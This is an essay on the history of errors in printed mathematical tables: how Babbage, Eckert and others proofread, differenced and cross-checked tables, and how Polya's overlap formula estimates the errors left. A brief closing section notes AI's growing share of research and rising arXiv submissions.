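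The logarithm of 11,275 is one of these cases. Its decimals are 0.0521165505 4999814, so the tenth digit should stay at 5. But rounding to fourteen places changes the ending to 5000, and rounding that to ten places turns the 5 into a 6. The astronomer J. W. L. Glaisher pointed out the error in 1872. Comrie later found it in J. T. Peters's ten-place table of 1922, as he reported in *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1947). Peters had listed the entries that needed 15 or 16 decimals for correct rounding but missed this one.

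A comparison tests only the digits that both tables contain. When Comrie's staff compared the proofs of a new six-figure table with Peters's table, they were surprised to find two errors in the older one. One was at 69,731, where Peters had 8434358934 instead of 8434258934. The comparison could not have revealed errors beyond the sixth decimal in Peters's table.

A disagreement between two tables does not show which one is wrong, and checkers sometimes trusted the wrong one. While Babbage's table of logarithms was in proof, readers checking it against uncorrected older tables changed the last four digits of the logarithm of 24,626 from 3939, which was correct, to 3940.

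If every available table has the same error, comparison cannot find it. In 1872 A. W. Whitcom of Milwaukee told Sang that the last digit of the logarithm of 52,943 was wrong in Sang's seven-place table. Sang, in *Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*, traced the mistake to another misprint in Vlacq, whose value ended in 85868 instead of 85468. The resulting error was also in tables by Sherwin, Taylor, Callet, Hutton and Babbage. Babbage had compared his proofs with the tables of Callet, Hutton and Taylor, but none of them could have revealed this error.

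Sang's own calculations covered only the numbers above 100,000, so they had not protected this part of his table. He confirmed the correction by using the fact that 52,943 is 11 × 4,813:

log 4,813 + log 11 = 0.682415861677 + 0.041392685158 = 0.723808546835.

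## Typesetting and proofreading

After a table-maker's figures had passed every check, they still had to be printed, and readers would notice a misspelt word much sooner than a wrong digit.

### How right figures went wrong on the page

A compositor could misread his copy, especially if it was handwritten, and set a wrong digit. Babbage's printer worked from Callet's printed tables, which Babbage first had compared with Vega's ten-place logarithms. The readers marked in red every final digit that Callet had rounded up, and the printer was to put a small dot under each one.

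A compositor who read the copy correctly could still pick up the wrong piece of type, or set the right one upside down, so that a 9 looked like a 6. In Taylor's tables, the logarithm of the cotangent of 4° 4′ 49″ ends in 66976 instead of 66979. Lardner took this to be the only press error among the nineteen errors he examined. He thought the compositor might have turned the 9 over, but considered it more likely that an inking pad had pulled the digit out during printing and a pressman had put it back upside down. He explained the swapped digits in Vlacq in much the same way.

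Even a correct digit could mislead if the printer set it in the wrong size. Babbage gave the first three decimals of the logarithms at the left of the page and only the last four for each entry. When the third decimal changed partway along a line, he had the fourth decimal set in smaller type from that point to the end of the line. The logarithm of 13,588 is 0.1331555, but its line starts with 132, so the first 1 of 1555 should have been small. The printer set it at full size, so anyone who followed Babbage's rule would have read 0.1321555, which is 10,000 last-place units too low.

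A note in the *Philosophical Magazine* for June 1827, which Roegel reprints, gave this as the only error then known in the table besides those Babbage had already listed. In 1848 A. D. Stanley, who was compiling his own tables, reported the same mistake in eleven other entries in the second edition.

### What a stereotype plate fixed in place

Stereotype plates kept digits from falling out and allowed new editions to be printed without resetting the type. Babbage wrote that small alterations to the plates were still possible, so tables might eventually become perfect through "the gradual extirpation of error" (quoted in Campbell-Kelly).

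Callet's tables, the first to be stereotyped, suggest that errors in stereotyped tables could be corrected between impressions. The 1795 edition had all six errors that Babbage traced to Vlacq, but he found none of them in the impressions that were recent in his time. Two copies with the same title could therefore have different figures, so a checker had to know which impression they were using.

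Changing a plate cost much more than changing loose type, and mistakes could stay in print for years. Babbage's book included small tables to help users interpolate, each placed beside the entries it applied to. Roegel found that many of them were misplaced in the part of the table above 100,000. The one for a difference of 407 was 13 lines out of place, and the error was still in the 1841 edition, 14 years after the first.

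For the 1912 edition the publisher had the entire table typeset again, presumably because the plates were lost or unusable. This risked new errors in every entry, which reusing the plates had avoided. Campbell-Kelly thinks Babbage would have disapproved, especially since the publisher could have reproduced the old pages photographically.

### Babbage's nine readings

Babbage described his proofreading in the preface to his 1827 table of logarithms. Readers compared the first proofs with three tables, sent their corrections to the printer, and compared the revised proofs with three tables. The printer then cast the plates, and readers checked proofs taken from the plates.

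| Reading | Proofs | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | The marked copy of Callet |
| 2 | First | Hutton, 1804 |
| 3 | First | Vega, 1794, to ten places |
| 4 | Revised | Vega up to 100,000, then Callet |
| 5 | Revised | Briggs, 1633, up to 20,000 |
| 6 | From the plates | Vega up to 47,500 |
| 7 | From the plates | Gardiner, 1742 |
| 8 | From the plates | Taylor, 1792 |
| 9 | From the plates | Taylor again, with different readers |

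Most of the tables on this list descended from Vlacq's, so the list is less varied than it looks. The fifth reading may have used one of Vlacq's own books. Babbage credited the *Trigonometria Artificialis* of 1633 to Briggs in his preface, but to Vlacq in a paper he wrote a few weeks later.

The fourth reading also turned up 93 logarithms that ended in 500 in Vega's table, so rounding them to seven places depended on digits Vega had not printed. That is about the expected number, since 1 in 1,000 of some 90,000 entries should end that way. For example, Vega gave the decimals of the logarithm of 10,117 as 0050517500, which seems to round up to 0050518. To twelve places they are 005051749993, so the correct rounding is 0050517. Babbage had many of the doubtful values calculated to fifteen places and looked up others in de Prony's manuscripts in Paris.

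Before the printer cast the plates, the readers found 32 errors: ten wrong figures in the logarithms, four in the differences and eighteen in the dots. Eight of the ten wrong figures were on the first sheet, which the printers set before their own system was running properly. After casting, the readers found seven more errors in the logarithms and one in the differences.

More than half of the 32 errors were therefore in the dots, which few users needed. Babbage wrote that the dots were much harder to correct than the figures. They were also harder to check, because a reader needed either the marked copy of Callet or a table with more than seven places. Of the four readings from the plates, only the sixth reading used such a table, and it stopped at 47,500. Babbage reported no wrong dots at this stage, but nobody could have found any in the rest of the table, which was more than half of it.

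The seven errors found late in the logarithms are worrying because they were found after five readings. If all seven had been there from the start, those readings would have caught only 10 of 17 errors. But the readers introduced at least one of the seven by changing 3939 to 3940 at 24,626.

The 1827 note attributed this to new readers who used uncorrected tables for the fourth to sixth readings. But according to the preface, they used Vega's table for this number, and it had the right value. At least one of the two accounts must be incomplete. Readers might also have missed the error in the seventh reading, because Gardiner's printed table gave 3940 too, although Taylor's gave 3939.

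The later readings went less smoothly than the preface suggests. Campbell-Kelly reports that the printer went bankrupt in the summer of 1826, just before Babbage was due to visit Paris, and that the move to another firm took some weeks. Thomas Colby, who supervised all the readings after the third, was about to leave for the Irish survey. He admitted to skimping on the proofreading, "particularly in the latter part of the work". He did some of the remaining proofreading in a tent on a mountain nearly 3,000 feet high, in wind and rain.

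### Were there only nine errors?

History of Information's *The Most Widely Used Work of Computer Pioneer Charles Babbage...* states that the first edition had only nine errors and that nobody found more in later editions. The nine are the items in Babbage's errata list, seven in the logarithms and two in the differences. His readers had found these errors too late to correct them in the printed sheets, so the list cannot show how many errors the readers had missed.

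In 1845 William Galbraith reported two more wrong logarithms, at 102,467 and 106,888, which were 90 and 100 units too high in the eighth decimal. The *Astronomical Journal* published the first again in 1854. August Gernerth listed both in 1863, along with a one-unit error at 103,000. Three people reported the error at 102,467 within 18 years, apparently because owners of the book did not see each other's corrections.

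Roegel points to a much longer list in the *Index of Mathematical Tables* by Fletcher, Miller, Rosenhead and Comrie. These four compilers made the comparison that found 450 last-figure errors (about 1 entry in 18) and two serious errors, probably Galbraith's, among the table's 8,000 entries above 100,000. They still called Babbage's table "one of the most accurate ever printed", but recommended a German table of 1910 for numbers above 100,000.

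Roegel traces the last-figure errors to Callet, who did not take much trouble over final digits. For numbers below 100,000, Babbage's readers could correct Callet's table using Vega's ten-place logarithms. Above 100,000, the fourth reading compared the proofs with Callet's table, but the printer had set them from that same table, so this could reveal the compositor's mistakes but not Callet's. Hutton's table was little help because it contained the same two errors, as Galbraith found, and Gardiner's stopped at 102,100.

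The nine readings therefore worked quite well against typesetting errors, but the readers could not correct figures when they had no better source. The readings were also less effective on the rest of the book. Roegel found many errors in the list of constants at the end, and later editions left most of them uncorrected.

### Reading aloud, reading silently and differencing

Babbage writes in his preface that his readers "read" the proofs with other tables, but he does not say whether they read aloud. Reading aloud and reading silently are suited to catching different errors.

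When one person reads aloud and another follows the proof, neither has to look back and forth between two pages. If the compositor has left out a line, the listener notices within a few digits. But this takes two people, and the listener can mishear a five as a nine. The listener also can't check dots or type sizes unless the reader mentions them. The faulty logarithm of 13,588 would have sounded correct, because the reader would say "one, five, five, five" whether the first digit was large or small.

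Someone who compares the pages silently can see such details and needs no partner. But they have to find their place again after every glance, and may skip a line or think they see in the proof the digit they have just read in the copy. The shape of the digits could affect how often these mistakes happen. Babbage used digits of nearly equal height so that they would not intrude on the space between the lines. Comrie later went back to digits that rise above and fall below the line, which he considered less tiring to read and harder to confuse.

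Babbage's nine readings involved roughly 700,000 comparisons. At ten seconds per comparison, two readers would have needed about 250 working days, half the labour of recalculating the table once at de Prony's pace.

Differencing the printed figures checks the page without using another table, so it can reveal errors that appear in both the proof and the copy. Babbage's own errata show what this check would have added. The final column below assumes that the checker takes second differences, which rounding alone can change by no more than two units in the last place.

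| Number | Printed ending | Correct ending | Error in last-place units | Would differencing show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,626 | 3940 | 3939 | +1 | No |
| 44,160 | 0201 | 0291 | −90 | Yes |
| 51,880 | 0000 | 7150000 | Leading 715 missing | No, if the checker supplies the 715 |
| 85,289 | 8920 | 8930 | −10 | Yes |
| 98,213 | 1689 | 1690 | −1 | No |
| 102,767 | 5568 | 5368 | +200 | Yes |
| 107,638 | 6552 | 6562 | −10 | Yes |

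Differencing would have found four of the seven. It would also have exposed the errors at 102,467 and 106,888, which no comparison with Callet could reveal. Finding the one-unit errors required a reader with a more accurate table, and finding the missing 715 required someone to look at the page. Differencing and proofreading miss different errors, so a table-maker who could do both had good reason to. The overlap between the errors found in two separate readings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed.

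### Errors made while correcting errors

Even after a proofreader finds and marks a mistake, the printer can misread the mark, remove the wrong piece of type, insert the wrong replacement or disturb the neighbouring type.

Sometimes a correction marked on a proof was not printed. Trinity College Dublin's *Table of the logarithms of the natural numbers from 1 to 108000* describes a proof copy that Babbage apparently sent to Colby. In the introduction, Colby crossed out "same" and wrote "preceding" above it, but the first edition still has "same".

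Resetting a page could also introduce errors into parts that had been correct. When Pitiscus corrected the first 86 pages of the *Opus Palatinum*, the printer swapped the words *basis* and *hypothenusa* at the bottom of page 7. The uncorrected copies have them in the right places, so Lardner recommended using the mistake to recognise a corrected copy.

Published corrections had the same weakness, including the *Nautical Almanac*'s corrections to Taylor's tables. In Roegel's reprint of Galbraith's letter, the corrected logarithm for 106,888 is 02882895, but the true value is 02892895. An owner who copied the whole correction into Babbage's table would have replaced an error of 100 units with one of 10,000.

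The *American Air Almanac* gives a rare count of how often corrections failed. It listed the positions of the sun, moon and planets at ten-minute intervals for use in aircraft. Wallace Eckert took charge of it in 1940, when he became director of the Nautical Almanac Office at the US Naval Observatory. According to Columbia University Computing History's *World War II American Air and Nautical Almanacs*, the office calculated and printed the 1941 figures on an IBM accounting machine, and compositors then set them by hand in movable type.

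The first page proofs of a year's almanac had 840 errors in 730 pages of about 3,000 figures each, or roughly one wrong figure in 2,600. The proofs Babbage's readers saw had been much cleaner, with ten wrong figures in about 400,000 digits of logarithms. His printers may have corrected many mistakes before sending the proofs out.

After the printer of the *Air Almanac* corrected the first proofs, the new proofs had 68 errors, all caused by faulty correction of earlier ones, or about one for every twelve errors in the first proofs. If later rounds had gone equally badly, the second would have left five or six errors and the third perhaps one or none. After each round, the office would have had to check the whole pages again, not only the places it had marked, because a correction can spoil a neighbouring digit. Eckert's staff continued until they had removed all the errors they could find.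 He called the process costly and "demoralizing".

### Letting the cards drive the printer

Eckert complained that it was unsatisfactory "to have almost perfect data and have it mutilated in the printing". His solution was to print the tables without a compositor. The data were already on punched cards, which record each digit as a hole in a column, and a machine could print directly from them.

An ordinary accounting machine could not fit enough characters on a line. For the almanacs of 1942 to 1945, the office used a modified machine with half-width type. It printed the odd-numbered card columns in one pass and the even-numbered ones in another, shifted by half a space. This gave 12 characters to the inch instead of six.

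Starting with the 1946 edition, the office used a card-operated typewriter that Eckert had specified in 1941, so nobody had to retype the figures. The machine could print bold and small figures, and a master card controlled the spacing. Typewriters good enough for book pages and typesetting machines run by paper tape already existed, but Columbia University Computing History's *The Naval Observatory Table Printer* points out that neither reduced the chance of error, because someone had to work a keyboard to operate the typewriters or punch the tape.

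The office still checked the result. Frederick Hollander of the Naval Observatory described the method in IBM's *Proceedings*. The printer made a photographic plate and returned a proof from it. Operators typed the whole proof, line by line, onto a new set of cards, and a machine compared these with the cards that had produced the page. For the *Air Almanac*, this meant typing 730 pages a year, each with 72 lines. Hollander admitted that the method sounded painful, but said it was the most accurate and turned out to be the fastest.

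The arrangement works because the operator's mistakes rarely hide the printer's. Suppose an operator hits a wrong key once in 1,000 times. A misprinted digit will escape only if the operator mistypes it and happens to hit the digit that should have been there:

1/1,000 × 1/9 = 1/9,000.

Even if a year's pages had contained 840 misprints, the chance that any of them went undetected would have been less than one in ten. But the operator's own slips would also have caused about 2,200 false alarms, each of which someone could settle by looking at the page.

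The comparison could only show that the page matched the cards. An error in the original cards would appear on both the page and the new cards, so the office also differenced the figures, some of them up to the sixth order. The comparison also left out the layout codes, because operators did not retype them. It would still have caught a faulty code that changed a digit, but it might have missed one that only moved the digit or changed its style. The typewriter could not print the headings, which were either already on the paper or pasted in afterwards, so staff had to check them by eye.

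Hollander worried most about cards getting out of order, because people had to carry large decks from one machine to another. A misplaced card could go unnoticed long enough to do serious damage. If it was already in the wrong place when the page was typed, the new cards would be in the same wrong order and the comparison would not reveal the error.

Differencing could catch many such mistakes, and for the moonrise and moonset tables the office had another check. On any given day the two times add up to nearly the same total at every latitude. Hollander's sample page for 4 September 1950 gives these values for the northern hemisphere and the equator:

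| Latitude | Moonrise | Moonset | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50° N | 21:25 | 14:15 | 35:40 |
| 40° N | 22:17 | 13:24 | 35:41 |
| 30° N | 22:52 | 12:50 | 35:42 |
| 0° | 24:06 | 11:39 | 35:45 |

If someone had put the moonrise for 30° on the line for 40°, the sum of moonrise and moonset on that line would have jumped by 35 minutes. An error that made moonrise too early and moonset too late by the same amount would have left the sum unchanged.

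Columbia University Computing History reports that nobody ever found an error in Eckert's wartime almanacs. Some errors could have gone unreported, because a navigator who ended up a few miles off course could have blamed many other things. But the armed forces used millions of copies, and the office had tested the same figures by differencing and by comparing cards, so few errors large enough to matter are likely to have gone unnoticed.

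## Errors that reached print and estimates of those left

Tables went on sale with errors that no check had caught, and users later found some of them. Historians can count only reported errors. The best-known counts, in Lardner's 1834 article, sound alarming but give little information about how large the errors were or what damage they did.

### Lardner's counts

Lardner picked forty volumes of tables at random from the catalogue of a private library that held 140, and added up the errors that the publishers admitted in their errata. He counted over 3,700, or about 93 per volume.

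He also gave figures for particular works. Someone recomputed a single page of the multiplication table that Charles Hutton had calculated for the Board of Longitude and found about forty errors. One person found over a thousand errors in the first edition of the *Tables Requisite*, a set of about thirty tables that navigators needed alongside the *Nautical Almanac*. Francis Baily found more than 500 in the solar and lunar tables used to calculate the *Almanac*. The Board's tables for correcting lunar distances came with seven folio pages of errata, which listed more than 1,100 errors and contained many errors of their own.

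Lardner argued that for every error someone happened to notice, a great many must have escaped. Swade objects that Lardner ignored the gradual "purification" of tables, as people used and corrected them over decades or even centuries. A long errata list could mean that a table was bad, or that people had searched it thoroughly. An owner who copied in the corrections might have had a more accurate table than someone whose publisher had never looked for errors.

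Swade also thinks the article harmed the engine it was meant to promote. The article came out a year after a dispute between Babbage and his engineer, Joseph Clement, had stopped construction. Lardner presented the engine as the cure for errors in tables, although four of Babbage's five papers about it in 1822 had explored its mathematical uses. Experts therefore judged it as a way of making tables, and George Airy in England, Nils Selander in Sweden and Joseph Leverrier in France rejected it. A short biography, the Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner*, adds that experts disagreed about whether errors in tables were a serious problem.

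Swade complains that Lardner presented eliminating errors as the whole purpose of Babbage's project. He does not dispute the counts, and he accepts that mistakes in astronomical tables gave Babbage the idea for the engine in 1821.

### What harm the errors did

Lardner named no ship whose wreck had been traced to a wrong figure in a table. Some later writers have blamed bad tables for disasters at sea, a claim that would need such a case to support it. The damage Lardner could document was to other tables. In 1778 Johann Schulze published a collection that included the faulty cotangents and cosecants of the *Opus Palatinum*, 171 years after Pitiscus had corrected them. Schulze had used the Berlin Academy library's copy, which still had the old pages.

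A better estimate of the danger to navigators comes from the journal *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*, which ran a regular column of errata from 1943. That year, C. H. Smiley reported in *Mathematical Tables—Errata* on the sixth edition of H.O. 208, a book of tables American sailors and airmen used to work out their positions. The Ladd Observatory had recalculated two of the book's tables on punched-card machines and found 2,892 errors.

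This is nearly as many as Lardner counted in forty volumes, but 2,689 of the errors were only one unit in the last place, and the largest was 26 units. Smiley calculated that the worst of them could put a ship or aircraft off by about 4.4 nautical miles, but thought this would probably never happen in ordinary navigation. Lardner did not give the sizes of his errors, so nobody can tell how many of the thousand in the *Tables Requisite* would have mattered to a sailor.

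### Taylor's nineteen errors

The list of errors in Michael Taylor's logarithms of 1792 is more informative than Lardner's totals, because it gives the digits. A French calculator had completed a similar table before he learned of Taylor's, and then decided not to publish. Babbage later bought the manuscript, and Thomas Young directed a comparison of the two tables. Lardner thought it quite certain that Taylor and the French calculator had worked independently.

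| Logarithm of | Printed ending | Correct ending | Error in last-place units |
|---|---|---|---|
| cot 1° 35′ 55″ | 43671 | 42671 | +1,000 |
| cot 4° 4′ 49″ | 66976 | 66979 | −3 |
| sin 4° 23′ 38″ | 43107 | 43007 | +100 |
| sin 4° 23′ 39″ | 43381 | 43281 | +100 |
| sin 6° 45′ 52″ | 10001 | 11001 | −1,000 |
| cos 14° 18′ 2″ | 3398 | 3298 | +100 |
| tan 18° 1′ 56″ | 5064 | 6064 | −1,000 |
| cot 21° 11′ 14″ | 6062 | 5962 | +100 |
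| tan 23° 48′ 19″ | 6087 | 5987 | +100 |
| cot 23° 48′ 19″ | 3913 | 4013 | −100 |
| sin 25° 5′ 4″ to 25° 5′ 9″ | 3173 to 3398 | 3183 to 3408 | −10 each |
| tan 28° 19′ 39″ | 6302 | 6402 | −100 |
| tan 35° 55′ 51″ | 1681 | 1581 | +100 |
| cos 37° 29′ 2″ | 5503 | 5603 | −100 |

Lardner blamed a misplaced piece of type for the error of three units and mistakes in carrying for the other eighteen. The evidence for carrying is strongest where two digits changed together, as in 6062 for 5962, because a compositor would be unlikely to get both wrong in just this way. Seven of the other errors are single digits that are wrong by one. If a compositor had picked the wrong digits at random, the chance that all seven would be off by one is about 1 in 37,000. But he could have taken type from the neighbouring compartment of his case, so some of the seven may be misprints.

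Lardner counted twelve separate slips, but there were probably only eleven, because he counted the errors in the tangent and cotangent of 23° 48′ 19″ as two. The logarithms of an angle's tangent and cotangent always add up to the same round number. The correct endings, 5987 and 4013, add up to 10,000, and so do the wrong ones, 6087 and 3913. Someone probably got one logarithm wrong and then subtracted it from the round number to get the other.

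The six wrong sines that came from one forgotten carry end at 25° 5′ 9″, and the two wrong sines near 4° end at 4° 23′ 39″. Both runs stop just before a multiple of ten seconds, and none of the nineteen errors falls on one. This suggests that Taylor's computers already had a value for every tenth second and filled in the nine between. Checking the end of each run against the next of those values would have revealed both mistakes. But if the French calculator started from the same values, comparing the two tables could not have revealed an error in those values.

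Differencing would have exposed all nineteen. Near 25° 5′ the logarithm of the sine increases by about 45 units per second, but in Taylor's table it increases by 35 going into the six wrong values and by 55 coming out of them. Checking that log tan = log sin − log cos would also have worked, because rounding can upset this relation by only one unit and the smallest of the errors is three. But that check would have required 162,000 subtractions, one for each angle up to 45° in Taylor's table.

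### The correction that needed correcting

The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed this list with the angle for one of the cosines as 4° 18′ 3″, and the *Almanac* for 1833 changed it to 14° 18′ 2″. Lardner wrote that the change had introduced a new and much larger error. He gave the correct angle as 14° 18′ 3″ and said the *Almanac* for 1836 would have to print an "erratum of the erratum of the errata".

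Lardner was wrong about the angle in this story, which has become a standard example of how hopeless it was to correct tables by hand. The list changes an ending of 3398 to 3298, so the correct angle must be the one whose cosine has a logarithm ending in 3298.

| Source | Angle given | Correct ending of the logarithm of its cosine |
|---|---|---|
| *Almanac* for 1832 | 4° 18′ 3″ | 7753 |
| *Almanac* for 1833 | 14° 18′ 2″ | 3298 |
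| Lardner's proposal for 1836 | 14° 18′ 3″ | 3292 |

The 1832 list had both the degrees and the seconds wrong, and the 1833 correction fixed both. Lardner seems to have assumed that only the degrees needed changing.

Lardner said only, in July 1834, that the correction "will be necessary". Some later accounts quote his wording as if it came from the *Almanac* for 1836, but his article is not evidence that anyone printed the correction, and the *Almanac*'s staff would have had good reason not to.

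The list in Lardner's article has another wrong angle, which he does not mention. It gives the first cotangent as that of 1° 35′ 35″, but the ending 42671 belongs to the cotangent of 1° 35′ 55″. The mistake could have been made in the *Almanac*, by Lardner or by a later copyist.

### Good and bad tables in the journal's errata

As the NSA said, people found few errors in the Mathematical Tables Project's publications. One was in the Project's 1943 volume of tangents, which gave the tangent of 1.5708 as −27224.18084. The correct value is −272241.80841, ten times as large. J. A. Macdonald, a reader in Australia, reported the error in *Mathematical Tables—Errata* in 1947.

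The other two known cases are milder. In 1953, Yvonne Settle of the Midwest Research Institute reported to *Mathematical Tables—Errata* that the fourth volume of natural logarithms had 9.2834 in the argument column instead of 9.8234. When a new edition of the Project's 1940 sines and cosines came out in 1955, the journal's *Reviews and Descriptions of Tables and Books* noted one corrected argument and evidently no wrong function values.

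Two of these three errors were in the arguments. The checks that Roegel describes for the logarithms, such as differencing and sums of ten, tested the function values but not the numbers printed beside them. Differencing would not have helped with the wrong tangent either, because the values on either side of it are about 10,381 and −9,646, and the differences there are erratic even when every entry is right. Multiplying the tangent by the cotangent of the same number would have revealed the error, since the product would have been 0.1 instead of 1.

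A short list of errors can also mean that few people have looked. For the logarithms, at least, the comparison with Thompson's table is good evidence that there were few errors.

Earle Buckingham's *Manual of Gear Design* (1935) contains errors that a simple check would have caught. Its tables cover 183 pages, with no explanation of how Buckingham made or tested them. A journal reviewer listed 23 of the larger errors in the sines and cosines and 27 in the cotangents, along with hundreds of smaller ones. Five of the cotangent errors would have shown up in the second differences, which required only one more subtraction per line because Buckingham had already printed the first differences.

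His table for converting degrees to radians was worse, and the reviewer wrote that it would be difficult to match "this example of incompetent table-making". One degree is 0.0174532925 radians, but he used 0.01745329 and kept adding. By 18° the total was about four and a half units too low in the eighth decimal. He evidently noticed, because he raised the last four values by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units to hide the jump. Spreading the correction over four entries also made it look like ordinary rounding to anyone who took differences. He then carried on with the same faulty constant, and at 45° the error was more than seven units.

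Buckingham also gave fractions as decimals, and the reviewers found 27 mistakes or omissions in the part they examined. For 22/101 he printed 0.21789178 instead of 0.21782178. Adding this to 79/101, which is 0.78217822, gives 1.00007 instead of 1. The same check would have exposed all the others.

More careful table-makers also let large errors through. In a Smithsonian volume of elliptic functions from 1947, a column of about ninety values was wrong. G. W. Spenceley, who produced the volume with R. M. Spenceley, sent the journal a replacement. The column could have been smooth from top to bottom if it belonged to a slightly different function, but differences taken from one column to the next would have shown that it did not fit.

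### Errors that survived their own correction

Some errors stayed in print after people had found them. Leslie Comrie told the journal about one in H. Brandenburg's trigonometric tables, where the cotangent of 2° 46′ 32″ ended in 62694 instead of 62684. Comrie had marked the mistake in his copy of the 1923 edition and presumably told Brandenburg, but it was missing from Brandenburg's long list of corrections in 1927 and appeared again in the 1931 edition. Comrie then left it out of his own published list of errors in that edition.

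Brandenburg finally included the correction in a list in 1932, but a six-figure table he published that year contained the same error. Comrie's proofreaders examined the new table and missed the error, which Alexander Katz of Jerusalem eventually reported. Second differences would have made an error of ten units obvious in a table with such close intervals.

Comparison with a faulty table also let errors survive. F. W. Hoffman checked a 1941 table of sines by Leo Hudson and E. S. Mills against one from the US Coast and Geodetic Survey. Wherever the two disagreed, he consulted more accurate sources, and found 32 errors in the last figure. The journal's editors then compared the sines with tables by Legendre and Andoyer and found three more. The Survey's table was wrong in the same three places, so Hoffman had seen no disagreement there.

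The errors in these tables can be sorted by the check that would most easily have caught them.

| Surviving error | Check |
|---|---|
| Taylor's nineteen logarithms, five of Buckingham's cotangents, Brandenburg's cotangent | Second differences |
| The column of elliptic functions | Differences across the page |
| Buckingham's radians | Separate calculation of the last entry |
| Buckingham's fractions | Adding pairs that should make 1 |
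| The Project's tangent of 1.5708 | Multiplying by the cotangent |
| Three sines in Hudson and Mills | Comparison with an independent table |
| One-unit errors in H.O. 208 | Recalculation with more decimals |
| The Project's misprinted arguments | Proofreading the argument column |

Differencing or checking a simple relation was enough to find most of the larger errors, and table-makers had known both methods for centuries. The one-unit errors took more work to find because someone had to recalculate the values.

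Some tables also need a full second computation because entries may be missing. In 1936 the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer published a list of composite numbers that behave like primes in a certain test. When Paul Poulet recomputed it, he found two numbers that did not belong and seven that were missing. A proofreader could not have noticed the missing ones, since the numbers follow no smooth pattern and every line on the page could be correct.

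A single relation could occasionally test a whole table at once. In 1954 Horace Uhler published the prime factors of the product of all the factorials from 1! to 1000!. The logarithms of these factors must have the same sum as the logarithms of the thousand factorials. Uhler used this equality to check a table of the logarithms of factorials that F. J. Duarte had published in 1927, and found two errors. One was a wrong digit at 99!, and the other was two swapped digits at 266!, where 1987 should have been 1897.

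### Estimating what remains

The simplest way to estimate the number of errors in a table is to check part of it and multiply. The journal's editor, Raymond Clare Archibald, did this for a four-page statistical table in a 1940 textbook by George Snedecor. He found at least 55 wrong figures on one page and suggested there might be 200 on all four. This method works if the pages are alike. Whoever recomputed the page of Hutton's book with forty errors may have chosen it because it looked bad, so multiplying forty by the number of pages in the book would be risky.

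If two people have read the whole table, the overlap between their lists of errors gives another estimate. Suppose one reader finds 30 errors and another finds 24, with 20 errors on both lists. The first reader has found 20 of the 24 errors that the second found, or five-sixths. If the first reader also found five-sixths of all the errors in the table, the total is 30 ÷ 5/6 = 36. Together the readers have found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34, so about two errors remain.

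Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the general rule. Let M be the unknown total, and let p and q be the chances that each reader notices a given misprint. The readers should find about Mp and Mq misprints, with about Mpq in common. If they actually find A and B, with C in common, then

AB/C ≈ (Mp × Mq)/(Mpq) = M,

and the number still unfound is about (A − C)(B − C)/C. In the example this is 10 × 4 ÷ 20 = 2.

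The idea is older than Polya's note. Bogomolny, in *Proofreading Example*, notes that William Feller's probability textbook already included the problem and remarked that Ernest Rutherford had used the method to count scintillations, the flashes of light that physicists once counted by eye. Polya assumed that the actual counts would be close to the expected ones. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives a theorem to support the estimate.

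The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If both readers had found 18 of the same errors instead of 20, the estimated total would be 40 and the number unfound would be four, twice as many as before.

A more serious problem is that the readers must find errors independently, which Polya called "an essential assumption". Readers who work in separate rooms can still fail this condition, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose a table has 100 errors, and each reader catches 90 per cent of the 50 easy ones but only 10 per cent of the 50 hard ones.

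| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the table | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reader | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Found by both | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Found by neither | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 41, or about 61 errors in total. The readers have found 59 between them, so it predicts that about two remain, but 41 actually remain. The two lists overlap heavily because both consist mostly of easy errors, which makes the readers look more thorough than they are.

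Errors that neither reader can find do not affect the estimate. If two people had checked Hudson and Mills's sines against the Survey's table, neither could have found the three errors that the two tables shared, and the formula would have given the same estimate however many such errors there were.

The estimate can also be too high if each reader tends to catch what the other misses, for example when one listens to the figures and the other looks for wrong type sizes. Their lists then have little in common, and a small overlap raises the formula's estimate of how many errors remain.

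Rereading the same proofs does not solve the problem of errors that are hard to spot. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, criticised a model that gave every misprint the same chance of detection. He pointed out that most readers spot "adn" far more easily than a misspelling in the title of a German journal. If the chances vary, a calculation based on the average chance always underestimates the number of errors left.

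For example, suppose there are 1,000 errors, and a reader catches half of them 95 per cent of the time and the other half 55 per cent of the time. Four readings would leave about twenty errors, nearly all from the harder half. The average rate of 75 per cent would give an estimate of only 1,000 × 0.25⁴, or about four. Tierney suggested grouping errors that are about equally easy to find and keeping a separate count for each group. In the table above, this would give the right total of 50 for both the easy and the hard errors, although half an error in common is too few to rely on in practice.

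The errors in Babbage's logarithms above 100,000 show why the grouping matters. Galbraith found two errors there, both among the three that Gernerth found, so the formula gives a total of 2 × 3 ÷ 2 = 3, which would mean that none remained. The later comparison with a better table found 452.

For the two serious errors alone, the estimate is 2 × 2 ÷ 2 = 2, which agrees with the later comparison. The other 450 were errors of one unit. Galbraith had reported none of these and Gernerth only one, so the formula cannot give an estimate without any errors in common. Even the agreement on the serious errors may be luck, because Gernerth could have copied Galbraith's two published corrections instead of finding the errors himself.

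## Repeating AI-produced research and the errors models share

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's family of language models, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is rough because it covers work done under human supervision and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but few people would dispute that the share rose.

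Papers are also arriving faster at arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in the last two of those years, according to Avasthi (2026). The totals do not separate AI-produced papers from others, though Boboris names AI tools as one cause of the increase.

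Volunteers screen these submissions, and the September papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Avasthi objects that this makes the amount of published science depend on how much time volunteers can spare. arXiv still received 42,000 papers in October, so the limit has not reduced the total so far (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

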